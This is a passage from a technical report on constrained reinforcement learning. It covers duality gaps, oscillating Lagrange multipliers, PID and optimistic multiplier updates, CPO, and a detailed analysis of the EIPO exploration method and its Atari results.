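When the gap is zero, the best multiplier gives the right value, but training with it may not give the right policy. At b = 7 and α = 1/6, B, C and every mixture of them have a Lagrangian of 12.5. An agent trained to maximize the Lagrangian might therefore learn C, which violates the constraint, or B, which satisfies it but is half a unit below the optimum.

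*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent can't learn the solution with any fixed pair of multipliers. The agent moves between a hub and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. Choosing between its two available moves at random solves the problem. Each site has its own multiplier. If both are below 1, the agent does best by being at the hub half the time, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent can't learn from it which policy to choose. The same difficulty can arise in other problems, because an unconstrained decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness,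 while a constrained one may need randomness.

One remedy is to average the policies that training produces as the multiplier moves back and forth around its best value. With neural networks this means storing all of them, since averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the current multiplier to the policy as an input and keep updating it after training. They prove that the long-run average reward then meets every constraint with probability one. In the example, such an agent would behave like B about half the time and like C the other half, so choosing b = 7 would not produce a policy that reliably earns about 7.

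An entropy bonus, which is a small reward for acting randomly, also removes the ties. The dual function then has a single slope at each point, and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this result. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, with a strictly convex penalty on the occupancy measure and strict feasibility, the constrained problem has the same unique solution as ordinary reinforcement learning with the right multiplier. That solution is optimal for the problem with the penalty included, so it may differ a little from the solution to the designer's original problem.

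### At the exact maximum, the multiplier has no upper limit

Now set b = 10, the highest true return any policy attains. The lines for A, B and C become 10, 12 and 13 − 6α, so d(α) = max(12, 13 − 6α). The minimum is 12, which B achieves, so there is no gap. But every α ≥ 1/6 gives this minimum, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

At b = 7, B's line sloped upwards, so large multipliers could not be optimal. When b is the exact maximum of J, as it is at b = 10, no policy is strictly feasible, so no line slopes upwards.

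Ding and colleagues give a bound that makes the role of strict feasibility clear. Suppose that some policy π̄ exceeds the level by ξ. With no gap, the dual function at the optimal multiplier α* equals P*, and it is at least the Lagrangian of π̄, so

P* ≥ J(π̄) + H(π̄) + α*ξ, and therefore α* ≤ ( P* − J(π̄) − H(π̄) ) / ξ

At b = 7, B exceeds the level by 3, and the bound is (12.5 − 12)/3 = 1/6, which is exact. Using A instead of B gives a looser bound of 0.83. At b = 10, no positive ξ exists, so the bound does not apply. Algorithms use such bounds to keep the multiplier in a finite range. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ding and colleagues' method caps the multiplier at 2/((1 − γ)ξ). Their guarantee on constraint violation contains a term 2/ξ, so the guarantee weakens as ξ shrinks.

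When the set of multipliers is unlimited, any α above 1/6 makes B the only policy that maximises the Lagrangian, so the agent needs no coin toss or averaging. This range of α corresponds to the safe range w < 6/7 for a fixed weight w on the proxy. The drawback is that an algorithm that follows the slope J − b exactly can never lower α, because the slope is negative for every policy short of the maximum and zero at the maximum. If α rises far while the agent is still learning, the proxy's relative weight, 1/(1 + α), becomes too small to guide it.

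With finitely many states and actions, a finite optimal multiplier still exists, because duality for linear programs requires only a feasible point and not a strictly feasible one. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove the corresponding result for long-run average rewards, where the set of occupancy measures can lack parts of the polytope's boundary. They need strict feasibility only to bound the multiplier. For discounted returns, one can calculate how large the multiplier has to be. The corners of the polytope correspond to policies without randomness, and α must be large enough that none of those with J < b scores above P*:

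α ≥ ( J(π) + H(π) − P* ) / ( b − J(π) )

There are finitely many corners, so the largest of these ratios is finite, but it can still be large. The ratio is 1/6 for C but 0.4/0.1 = 4 for policy D, which has J = 9.9 and H = 2.5. A policy that gained the same 0.4 in J + H but lost only 0.001 in true return would need α = 400.

### What continuous actions change

With continuous actions, the ratios can grow without limit. Imagine a task with a single decision, a number x between 0 and 1, where the true reward is 10 − x² and the proxy reward is 2 + x. Only x = 0 earns the maximum true return of 10, so with b = 10 the constrained optimum is P* = 12. The Lagrangian is

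L = 12 + x − (1 + α)x²

and its maximum, at x = 1/(2(1 + α)), is d(α) = 12 + 1/(4(1 + α)). This approaches 12 as α grows but never gets there. The gap is zero, but no finite multiplier is optimal, and every finite multiplier gives a policy with slightly less than the maximum true return. At α = 9 the agent chooses x = 0.05 and earns 9.9975, which is near enough for most purposes.

A real duality gap can appear if the proxy reward jumps. Change the proxy reward to 2 at x = 0 and 3 everywhere else, so that any departure from the best action, however small, earns an extra unit. P* is still 12. But for any α, an agent can bring the Lagrangian as close to 13 as it likes by choosing a small enough nonzero x, so the dual function equals 13 everywhere and the gap is 1. No multiplier can fix this, because the agent can make the loss of true return that it multiplies as small as it likes. *Learning-Based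 Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) ties strong duality to the continuity of the best value at the required level, and uses strict feasibility to ensure it. Here that continuity fails, because the best value drops from 13 to 12 when the required level reaches 10.

Adding a small tolerance ε, so that b = 10 − ε, makes the theorem apply to both versions of the task, because the action x = 0 then exceeds the level by ε and strict feasibility holds. In the version with the jump, the best attainable value under the relaxed constraint becomes 13, equal to the dual. In the smooth version with ε = 0.01, the optimum is x = 0.1, which earns a true return of 9.99 and a J + H of 12.09, and the optimal multiplier is 4. With ε = 0.0001, the multiplier is 49. A smaller tolerance loses less true return but needs a larger multiplier. Skalse and colleagues let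 their tolerance shrink towards zero during training, and in a task like this one the optimal multiplier would grow without bound.

### Neural networks bring back a small gap

The zero-gap theorem lets the agent use any policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number κ: for every policy, some setting of the network's parameters gives action probabilities that differ from it by at most κ in total in each state. Let D be the minimum of the dual function when the agent can use only the network's policies. Their second theorem states that D is at most P* and that

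P* − D ≤ (M + α′m) κ / (1 − γ)

where M is the largest size of r + h, m is the largest size of r, and α′ is the optimal multiplier after raising the required level by mκ/(1 − γ).

The theorem is stated for ordinary discounted returns, but its proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when converting occupancy measures to returns. The bound is correct if all returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1. For example, an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a room for good, there is no proxy reward, and the constraint is too loose to affect the result. The network always assigns leaving a probability of at least 0.5 per cent, so κ = 0.01. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 100 and the best network policy is worth about 67. The loss is therefore about 33, but the printed bound allows only 1. After rescaling, the loss is about 0.33, which is within the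 bound.

The paper says there is "(almost) no price to pay" for using a network. That is fair only if κ is much smaller than 1 − γ, a condition that becomes harder to meet as the agent looks further ahead. The bound is also uninformative when b is the exact maximum of J. The theorem raises the level above b, where no policy can meet it, so α′ is infinite. A tolerance makes the bound finite only if the tolerance is larger than that increase.

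Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in use don't approximate every policy, because they output only the action's mean and sometimes its variance. If the best policy steers left around an obstacle on half its runs and right on the other half, a network that outputs one average direction may steer into the obstacle. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) shows that a restricted class has no gap if strict feasibility holds and the occupancy measures of its policies, together with their limits, form a convex set. A network that could produce B and C but nothing between them would fail the convexity condition, and at b = 7 the gap of 0.5 would return.

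In Paternain and colleagues' test, an agent had to cross a grid world by one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. When they computed the best policy for each multiplier exactly, the gap almost vanished. When they took only one policy-gradient step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly. They then made the policy coarser by grouping cells and requiring the same behaviour throughout each group. The gap grew with group size, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful route.

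## How is the multiplier updated, and why does it oscillate?

Since J(π) − b gives the slope of the dual function, an algorithm can search for the best multiplier by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold α fixed and improve the policy on the reward (1 + α) r + h, for example with a few passes of PPO.
2. Measure the policy's true return and set α ← max(0, α − η( J(π) − b )), where η is a small step size.

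This primal-dual method uses gradient ascent on the policy and projected gradient descent on the multiplier α. The multiplier increases after a policy falls short of b and decreases after a policy exceeds it.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) makes two adjustments for neural networks. It trains a separate value network for each of the two rewards, since the multiplier may change too fast for one network to keep predicting their weighted sum. It also shrinks the policy gradient as the multiplier grows, so that a large multiplier doesn't cause a destructively large step.

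### The three policies with a moving multiplier

We return to policies B (J = 10, H = 2) and C (J = 4, H = 9), with b = 7. We leave out policy A because it never maximises the Lagrangian. We set η to 0.02, start α at 0.1, and assume that the agent finds the best policy for each α immediately.

| Update | α | Best policy | J − b | New α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | C | −3 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | C | −3 | 0.22 |
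| 3 | 0.22 | B | +3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.16 | C | −3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.22 | B | +3 | 0.16 |

From here α alternates between 0.16 and 0.22, on either side of the optimal 1/6, and the policy alternates between C and B. Averaged over one cycle, the true return is 7 and J + H is 12.5, the same as for the coin toss between B and C, but neither policy solves the problem by itself. A smaller step doesn't stop the switching. With η = 0.002, α ends up alternating between 0.166 and 0.172, and the policy still changes at every update.

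This is average-iterate convergence: the average over all the policies produced in training approaches the solution. The reason is simple bookkeeping. Each update raises α by at least η times the shortfall b − J, so after K updates

average shortfall ≤ ( final α − initial α ) / ( ηK )

If α stays bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero. In the example, it is 0.12/(0.02 × 100) = 0.06 after 100 updates, and the average true return is indeed 6.94. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore describe the multiplier as a memory of the accumulated deficit.

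Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the newest policy itself approaches the solution. Designers usually deploy the last network, so they need this property. In the example, they would get B or C depending on when they stopped training.

### Delay makes the swings larger

A neural network can't jump to the best policy for each new α. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on their task with a hub and two sites. The multiplier for one site passed the switching value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only at about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

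Stooke and colleagues explain this kind of swing with control theory. Apart from the floor at zero, α is a running total of past shortfalls, so the standard update is what engineers call integral control. When J climbs back to b, the shortfall is zero but α is at its peak, so the two curves are a quarter of a cycle apart. The large α keeps pushing J upwards, and α returns to its balancing value only after J has spent some time above b.

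Platt and Barr described the same behaviour in 1988 with the equation of a forced oscillator. If x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the shortfall b − J, then in continuous time

ẍ + Aẋ + ηg∇g = 0

where the dots are rates of change and A acts as friction. A comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If it is positive definite, the swings die out. In terms of occupancy measures, however, J and H are linear and have no curvature, so this source of friction is missing. A network's parameters do add curvature, but not reliably of the helpful sign.

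*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses an example in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. The updates are x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx, and expanding the squares shows that each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the pair is 64 per cent farther from the solution after 100 rounds than at the start.

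### Adding friction

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier. With Δ = b − J for the current shortfall, their rule is

α = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where I is the running total of shortfalls, with a floor at zero, and ∂ is the drop in J since the last update, or zero if J rose. The K's are constants, known as gains. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the standard update. The proportional term K_P Δ lowers α as soon as J starts to recover, without waiting for J to exceed b, and in the oscillator equation it adds friction that can't be negative. The derivative term raises α while J is falling, even if J is still above b.

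They tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with a cost for touching hazards. When a four-legged robot had to reach buttons, the standard update made the cost oscillate, and proportional control damped the oscillation at all four cost limits they tried. A much larger K_I also removed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes from one update to the next and lowered the robot's return. In another test, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

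The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards. In the three-policy example, multiplying the proxy reward by ten raises the balancing multiplier from 1/6 to about 10.7, and the standard update with η = 0.02 would need 177 steps to reach that value from 0.1. Stooke and colleagues correct for scale by using the ratio between the sizes of the two policy gradients. With that correction, changing the reward scale by a factor of 100 barely changed their training curves.

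Li and colleagues use an optimistic update, which extrapolates from the last two measurements by replacing the shortfall Δₖ with 2Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁. This equals Δₖ + (Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁), so the update is proportional-integral control with equal gains, except near the floor at zero. Their implementation applies it to the logarithm of α. If both players in the xy example extrapolate this way, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 40 per cent in 100 rounds instead of growing by 64 per cent.

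With exact updates, the last policy and multiplier provably converge to the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof requires strict feasibility, bounded rewards and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. With a neural network, the policy and multiplier are guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

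The penalty matters as much as the extrapolation because it removes ties such as the one between B and C, as an entropy bonus does. Without the penalty, no rule for setting α can solve the three-policy example.

Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to be helpful, subject to a constraint on harmlessness. The optimistic version met the constraint, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that make the standard method unstable, so the test shows that the optimistic method tolerates bad step sizes, not that it outperforms a well-tuned standard method.

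### Switching policies or solving for the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, which gives α to the policy as an input, uses the oscillation instead of damping it. During training, the algorithm draws multipliers at random, and the agent learns what to do for each one. The multiplier updates begin only at deployment, when the agent can switch at once between behaviours it has already learned. In one test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements. But the method requires someone to keep measuring the constrained reward after deployment, which is awkward when the true objective is slow or expensive to measure.

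*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces an algorithm, CPO, that computes the multiplier from scratch at each step instead of keeping a running total. CPO limits each step to policies close to the current one, a set called the trust region, and calculates the multiplier from linear approximations of the objective and the constraint there. Starting from B, with mixtures of B and C available, it would move towards C until J reached 7 and then stop.

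Translated to a constraint on J, their guarantee for each update is

J(new policy) ≥ b − √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state under the old policy. The guarantee is weak for long horizons. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a shortfall of about 140, although an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of only 100.

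CPO did much better than this in practice, keeping the cost close to the limit on simulated robots, while a primal-dual baseline often over- or under-corrected. On one task the baseline's cost jumped at about iteration 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. On the same task, a fixed penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a fixed penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

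When no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that improves only the constrained quantity. An untrained policy far below b would therefore train on J alone, without the proxy that was meant to guide it.

### Automatic updates against the best fixed multiplier

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) tested whether adjusting the multiplier during training does as well as knowing the best value in advance. They used PPO to train a simulated robot that turns and moves around a plane, on four navigation tasks called Circle, Goal, Button and Push. The robot maximises its task return while keeping its cost for unsafe behaviour at or below 25. In this report's notation, the cost is −J and b is −25.

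To trace how return and cost depend on the multiplier, they trained agents at about 25 fixed values per task, for example from 0 to 8 on Button. Each agent trained for ten million steps, and they plotted return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training, averaged over ten random seeds. The best fixed multiplier is the one at which the cost curve crosses 25. It differed from task to task, and there was no evident rule for predicting it. Larger multipliers gave lower returns.

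The standard automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and earned a higher return on Button and Push. With exact optimisation, no feasible policy could earn a higher return than the one the best fixed multiplier selects, so the gain must come from how training proceeds. The automatic multiplier started at 0.001, so agents first learned the task with almost no penalty and then reduced their cost, whereas agents with the fixed multiplier were cautious from the start. The runs on Push had not fully converged, so part of the difference there may come from learning speed.

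Spoor and colleagues then compared the standard update with proportional-integral control, using six random seeds. They measured violations as the share of time steps above the cost limit, counting from when training first reached that limit.

| Task | Best return, standard | Violations, standard | Best return, PI | Violations, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
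| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The controlled multiplier moved more smoothly on all four tasks, but this reduced violations on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the method is not plug-and-play. But they tried only one setting, with both gains at 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The method may have failed on Goal because the controller was too weak.

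### Violations in 2026 benchmarks

A larger comparison, in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), also found uneven results for controlled multipliers. It tested 12 methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues' controller earned a reward of 1,579, against 607 for the standard update, but on a navigation task it earned 6.4, against 21.8. The standard update finished 0.5 to 5.5 above the cost limit on four of the nine tasks.

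Belouadah and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the multiplier's delay. Their method, CSPO, adds an immediate correction whenever the policy violates the constraint. They divide the correction by the squared size of the constraint's gradient, so it is stronger where the cost responds less to changes in the policy. CSPO finished below the cost limit on all nine tasks, but on one task another method that also met the limit earned over 40 per cent more reward. The researchers warn that the gradient estimates may be noisy when costs are sparse. A sparse true reward would cause the same difficulty.

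Using more multipliers can make the oscillation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network For State-wise Safety In Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers constraints that must hold in every state, and uses a neural network to output a multiplier for each state. The standard update causes severe oscillations here, because an overshoot in one state's multiplier spreads through the network to those of neighbouring states.

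Even a steady multiplier controls only the average cost over episodes, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. To make these violations rarer, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) constrains a high quantile of the cost instead, which it estimates with a statistical model of extreme values.

### A safety limit is known in advance

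The robot benchmarks all limit a safety cost. The designer sets the limit at 25, and an agent can usually get below it by giving up some reward. When b is instead the best attainable true return, nobody knows its value during training, so the shortfall used in the update is a guess. Suppose the designer of the three-policy example guesses 10.5. The best policy, B, then always falls short by 0.5, so with η = 0.02 the multiplier keeps growing by 0.01 at every update.

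The starting point also differs. An untrained agent with a sparse true reward has J = 0, so with b = 10 the same update rule raises α by 0.2 each update. After 50 such updates from zero, α is 10 and the relative weight on the proxy, 1/(1 + α), has dropped from 1 to 0.09. This may happen before the agent has found any true reward.

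## How does EIPO enforce the constraint when the best true return is unknown?

EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022, sets b to the current true return of a second policy instead of the unknown maximum. The main policy learns from the true reward and an exploration bonus, while the second, task-only policy learns from the true reward alone. When the true reward is sparse, both policies start with a return near zero. The shortfall is therefore also near zero, so the multiplier doesn't climb before the agent has found any true reward.

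### From an unknown maximum to a second policy

Let π be the main policy and π_J the task-only policy. For the constraint J(π) = max J, the Lagrangian is

J(π) + H(π) + α( J(π) − max J(π_J) )

where the maximum is over all possible choices of π_J. Subtracting the largest J(π_J) gives the same result as choosing π_J to make the whole expression as small as possible. The problem therefore becomes

min over α ≥ 0, max over π, min over π_J of (1 + α) J(π) + H(π) − α J(π_J)

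Improving the main policy raises this expression, and improving the task-only policy lowers it. Its slope in α is J(π) − J(π_J), so α rises whenever the main policy has a lower true return than the task-only policy.

α falls when the main policy earns a higher true return than the task-only policy, which can happen while the task-only policy is still learning. The bonus then gets more relative weight. If the constraint used the exact maximum return instead, α could never fall. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, a weaker task-only policy makes the constraint less strict.

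### How one policy's data can estimate another's return

PPO needs fresh data from the policy it is improving. Running both policies in every iteration would use up data quickly, so EIPO runs one at a time and uses that policy's data to estimate the other's return. The estimate uses the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and let V be the value function of π₁ for the true reward. Along any run,

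r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V(s₀) = [r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)] + …

The term γV(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γV(s₁) in the second, and so on through the run. The same cancellation, with V as the potential, is why potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy.

Now average both sides over runs of π₂. Both policies start from the same states, so V(s₀) averages to J(π₁) and the left side becomes J(π₂) − J(π₁). On the right, r + γV(s′) averages to Q(s, a), so each bracket averages to A₁(s, a), the advantage under π₁. The result is the lemma:

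J(π₂) − J(π₁) = E₂[ A₁(s₀, a₀) + γA₁(s₁, a₁) + γ²A₁(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E₂ is the average over runs of π₂.

We can check this with the door with two locks. If π₁ turns the key half the time at each lock, it opens the door on a quarter of its runs, so its value is 0.25 at the first lock and 0.5 at the second. Turning the first key leads to the second lock, so that action has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Turning the second key opens the door, so its advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a policy that always turns the key, the advantages add up to 0.75, which is the difference between its return of 1 and π₁'s return of 0.25.

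The lemma is exact, but it averages over runs of π₂. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) points out that this makes it very hard to use directly, because training has not yet produced π₂. The usual approximation averages over runs of π₁ instead and multiplies each advantage by the probability ratio ρ = π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s). This corrects for how often π₂ takes each action in a state, but not for how often it reaches that state.

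EIPO then applies PPO's clipping with ε = 0.1, which limits how much a change that looks good can raise the objective but not how much one that looks bad can lower it. The table shows the effect on three new policies at the door, all estimated from runs of the policy that turns the key half the time.

| New policy | True change in J | Estimate with ratios | Estimate with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
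| Always turns the key | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Always walks away | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Turns the first key 55% of the time and the second 45% | −0.0025 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the estimate from the ratios alone leaves out a third of the gain because the old policy reached the second lock on only half its runs. Clipping then counts the new policy as turning each key only 10 per cent more often than before. In the second row, the estimated loss is twice the actual loss because the estimate still includes visits to a lock that the new policy never reaches.

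EIPO uses the clipped estimate, L, in place of J(π) − J(π_J) when it updates the multiplier:

α ← α − ηL

Chen and colleagues present L as a lower bound on the gap. The theory they draw on guarantees this bound by also subtracting a penalty for the largest divergence between the two policies. Clipping replaces that penalty but doesn't preserve the guarantee, and in the third row the estimate is slightly above the true change. More often the estimate will be too low, since clipping can only reduce it. This makes α too high, which favours the true reward over the bonus.

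The estimate can be less accurate the more the two policies differ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the average divergence between two policies' action choices bounds the mismatch between the states they visit. So the approximation is good when π and π_J act alike, but poor when the bonus has led the main policy into parts of the environment that the task-only policy never visits.

### The two stages

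EIPO alternates between a min-stage, which improves the task-only policy using data from the main one, and a max-stage, which does the reverse.

| | Min-stage | Max-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that collects the data | Main | Task-only |
| Policy that learns from the other's data | Task-only | Main |
| Quantity it learns from | αr + γV(s′) − V(s) | r + h + αA_J(s, a) |
| Auxiliary objective, on the acting policy's own data | J + H for the main policy | J for the task-only policy |
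| The stage ends when the min-max objective | stops falling | stops rising |

V is the main policy's value function for r + h, and A_J is the task-only policy's advantage for the true reward. Both quantities in the third row come from telescoping the min-max expression, as in the lemma. In the max-stage, a larger α gives more weight to actions that are better than the task-only policy's average behaviour.

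The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start in the min-stage, with α at 0.5.
2. Collect data with the acting policy, and update both policies with PPO's clipped objective.
3. Compute (1 + α)J(π) + H(π) − αJ(π_J) and compare it with the previous iteration. Stay in the stage if the value is still moving in the intended direction, and otherwise switch.
4. When a max-stage ends, update α with a step size of 0.005.

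Chen and colleagues first tried switching after every iteration and found that it hurt performance. They suspect that neither policy then trained for long enough. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the switching rule in the paper's text, because the pseudocode reverses the inequality for the max-stage.)

The two policies share most of one network, including the layers that process the screen image, and have separate output layers. This saves memory, but an update for one policy can damage the other through the shared layers. To prevent that, the auxiliary objectives add ordinary PPO training for whichever policy is collecting the data. They need no extra settings.

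### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

Besides clipping the ratios, EIPO makes an approximation in the max-stage. The derivation assumes that the two policies are identical when the stage begins, but the algorithm never resets one to match the other. Chen and colleagues leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

The second approximation is in the min-stage's value function. The derivation requires the value of (1 + α)r + h, but the researchers found this hard to fit with a network while α kept changing, so they use the value of r + h instead. The substitution would be harmless if the runs came from the task-only policy itself. The term γV(s′) − V(s) is potential-based shaping, so it would cancel along each run whatever function V was, and the task-only policy would still be learning to maximise J.

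The cancellation fails when the data comes from the other policy, because the states in the data stay the same however the policy in training changes. The task-only policy's update then favors actions that lead to states with a high V. Since V includes future bonuses, some of the bonus can influence a policy that is supposed to ignore it. In the max-stage, the bonus has too little influence instead. As the paper writes the quantity, the main policy gets credit for the bonus on the current step but not for bonuses that the action makes possible later. The auxiliary objectives compensate for both problems by training each policy on its own data with its own full advantage.

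### The navigation task and the path of α

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map designed to distract the agent. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal near the top. A corridor of red dots runs along the bottom, and the dots move to random positions at the start of each episode. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch around itself.

The bonus comes from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of a second network that has random, fixed weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. Because the dots keep moving, the corridor never becomes entirely familiar, and the agent keeps receiving a bonus there.

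Over five random seeds, the agent trained on the plain sum of reward and bonus did worst, because the corridor distracted it. The agent trained on the task reward alone did better, and EIPO did slightly better still. Chen and colleagues suggest that the task-only agent missed the goal in some runs.

The multiplier α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the goal, and rose after about a million steps as the true return climbed. Chen and colleagues read this as a shift from exploration to exploitation. The update rule allows a more specific reading, because it lowers α only when the main policy's estimated true return is above the task-only policy's. In the first 500,000 steps neither policy could get much true return, so the early fall must have come from rare successes or estimation errors. The later rise means that the main policy's estimated true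 return was below the task-only policy's. This could partly reflect a real shortfall and partly the pessimism that clipping builds into the estimate.

### Results on 61 Atari games

The main test used 61 Atari games, with at least five random seeds per method and game. Training lasted about 49 million frames, and twice that for *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is known for its very sparse rewards. The researchers compared methods by the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of the other on the same game, with a tie counting as half.

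EIPO beat task-only PPO with probability 0.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). PPO with the plain RND bonus, using the single weight that worked best across games, beat task-only PPO with probability 0.49 (0.46 to 0.52). On average, then, simply adding the bonus did not help, while EIPO benefited from it. EIPO also beat a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule, with probability 0.59.

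This measure ignores the size of each win, so individual scores are also useful. EIPO divides the true reward by a running measure of its spread, but the plain bonus does not, so the table includes a baseline with the same normalisation but no constraint.

| Game | Task-only | Plain bonus | Normalised, no constraint | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
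| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 137,036 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

The paper's leading examples are *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent without a bonus finds almost nothing, and *James Bond*, where an agent with the plain bonus loses most of its score. EIPO does well on both. On *James Bond*, however, normalising the bonus alone recovers the whole loss, and the constraint accounts for at most about 1,900 more points. *Star Gunner* is better evidence for EIPO, which scored three times as much there as an agent with the normalised bonus.

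On *Gopher*, by contrast, EIPO scored lower than the plain bonus, with 4,929 against 13,036. Normalisation again seems to be responsible for the drop, since the normalised bonus without the constraint scored only 2,860. The decaying bonus, which also used normalisation, reached 11,035, so a fixed schedule did better than the constraint on this game.

In the paper's table of mean scores, EIPO was 9 to 14 per cent below task-only PPO on *Gopher*, *Amidar*, *Asterix* and *Crazy Climber*, although a caption in the paper says that EIPO matched or outperformed task-only PPO in every game. Some of these differences may be noise, given the small number of runs, but they are still the kind of loss that the constraint is meant to prevent.

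EIPO could in principle have done well on the many easy games at the expense of the hard ones. To check, Chen and colleagues took the 30 games where the plain bonus beat task-only PPO and divided each method's gain over random play by task-only PPO's gain. The mean was 436 for EIPO and 385 for the plain bonus, but almost all of both figures comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the task-only score in the denominator is 0.2. The medians, which are more informative, were 1.13 for EIPO (1.06 to 1.23) and 1.22 for the plain bonus (1.17 to 1.26). So EIPO kept much of the bonus's benefit on these games, though perhaps not all of it.

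EIPO, the plain bonus and task-only PPO performed about equally well on a set of simulated robots. The rewards in those tasks are dense, so a bonus helps little.

### Could a well-chosen fixed weight do as well?

If EIPO only found a good constant weight for each game, a designer could get the same result by trying several weights. Chen and colleagues trained the RND agent on six games with five weights each, ranging from weights that made the bonus much smaller than the true reward to weights that made it much larger. Because the rewards have such different scales, the weights for *Enduro* alone ran from 0.1 to 38,800.

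No single bonus weight worked for every game. A bonus of about the same size as the true reward helped substantially on *James Bond* but hurt on *Yars' Revenge*. The type of game didn't show which weight would be best, either. *James Bond* is considered easy to explore, yet a large bonus did better there than a very small one. The paper reports that EIPO outperformed RND even when RND's weight was tuned for each game.

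Chen and colleagues conclude that EIPO benefits from changing the weight during training, not just from finding a good average value. The paths of α fit this view, since α rose over time in most games but fell in some. In *Carnival* it dropped near the end of training, just as the score jumped, when a decaying bonus would have been at its weakest. But the search covered only five constant weights on six games, so the best constant may lie between the values tried.

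### Is it the constraint, or just the second policy?

EIPO's policies have to stay similar for its estimates to work. That similarity might itself explain the gains, since staying close to the task-only policy could keep the main policy from optimising for the bonus. To test whether similarity alone explains the gains, the researchers adapted a method called Decoupled-RND. It also trains a task-only policy alongside the main one and penalises the main policy for diverging from it, but it doesn't compare their returns.

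Measured against task-only PPO, Decoupled-RND did no better than the normalised bonus alone. It scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with EIPO's 2,485. This makes sense because a task-only policy that has found no reward is a poor one to imitate, but its return of zero is easy to match. Constraining the main policy's returns rather than its behaviour therefore leaves it free to explore here.

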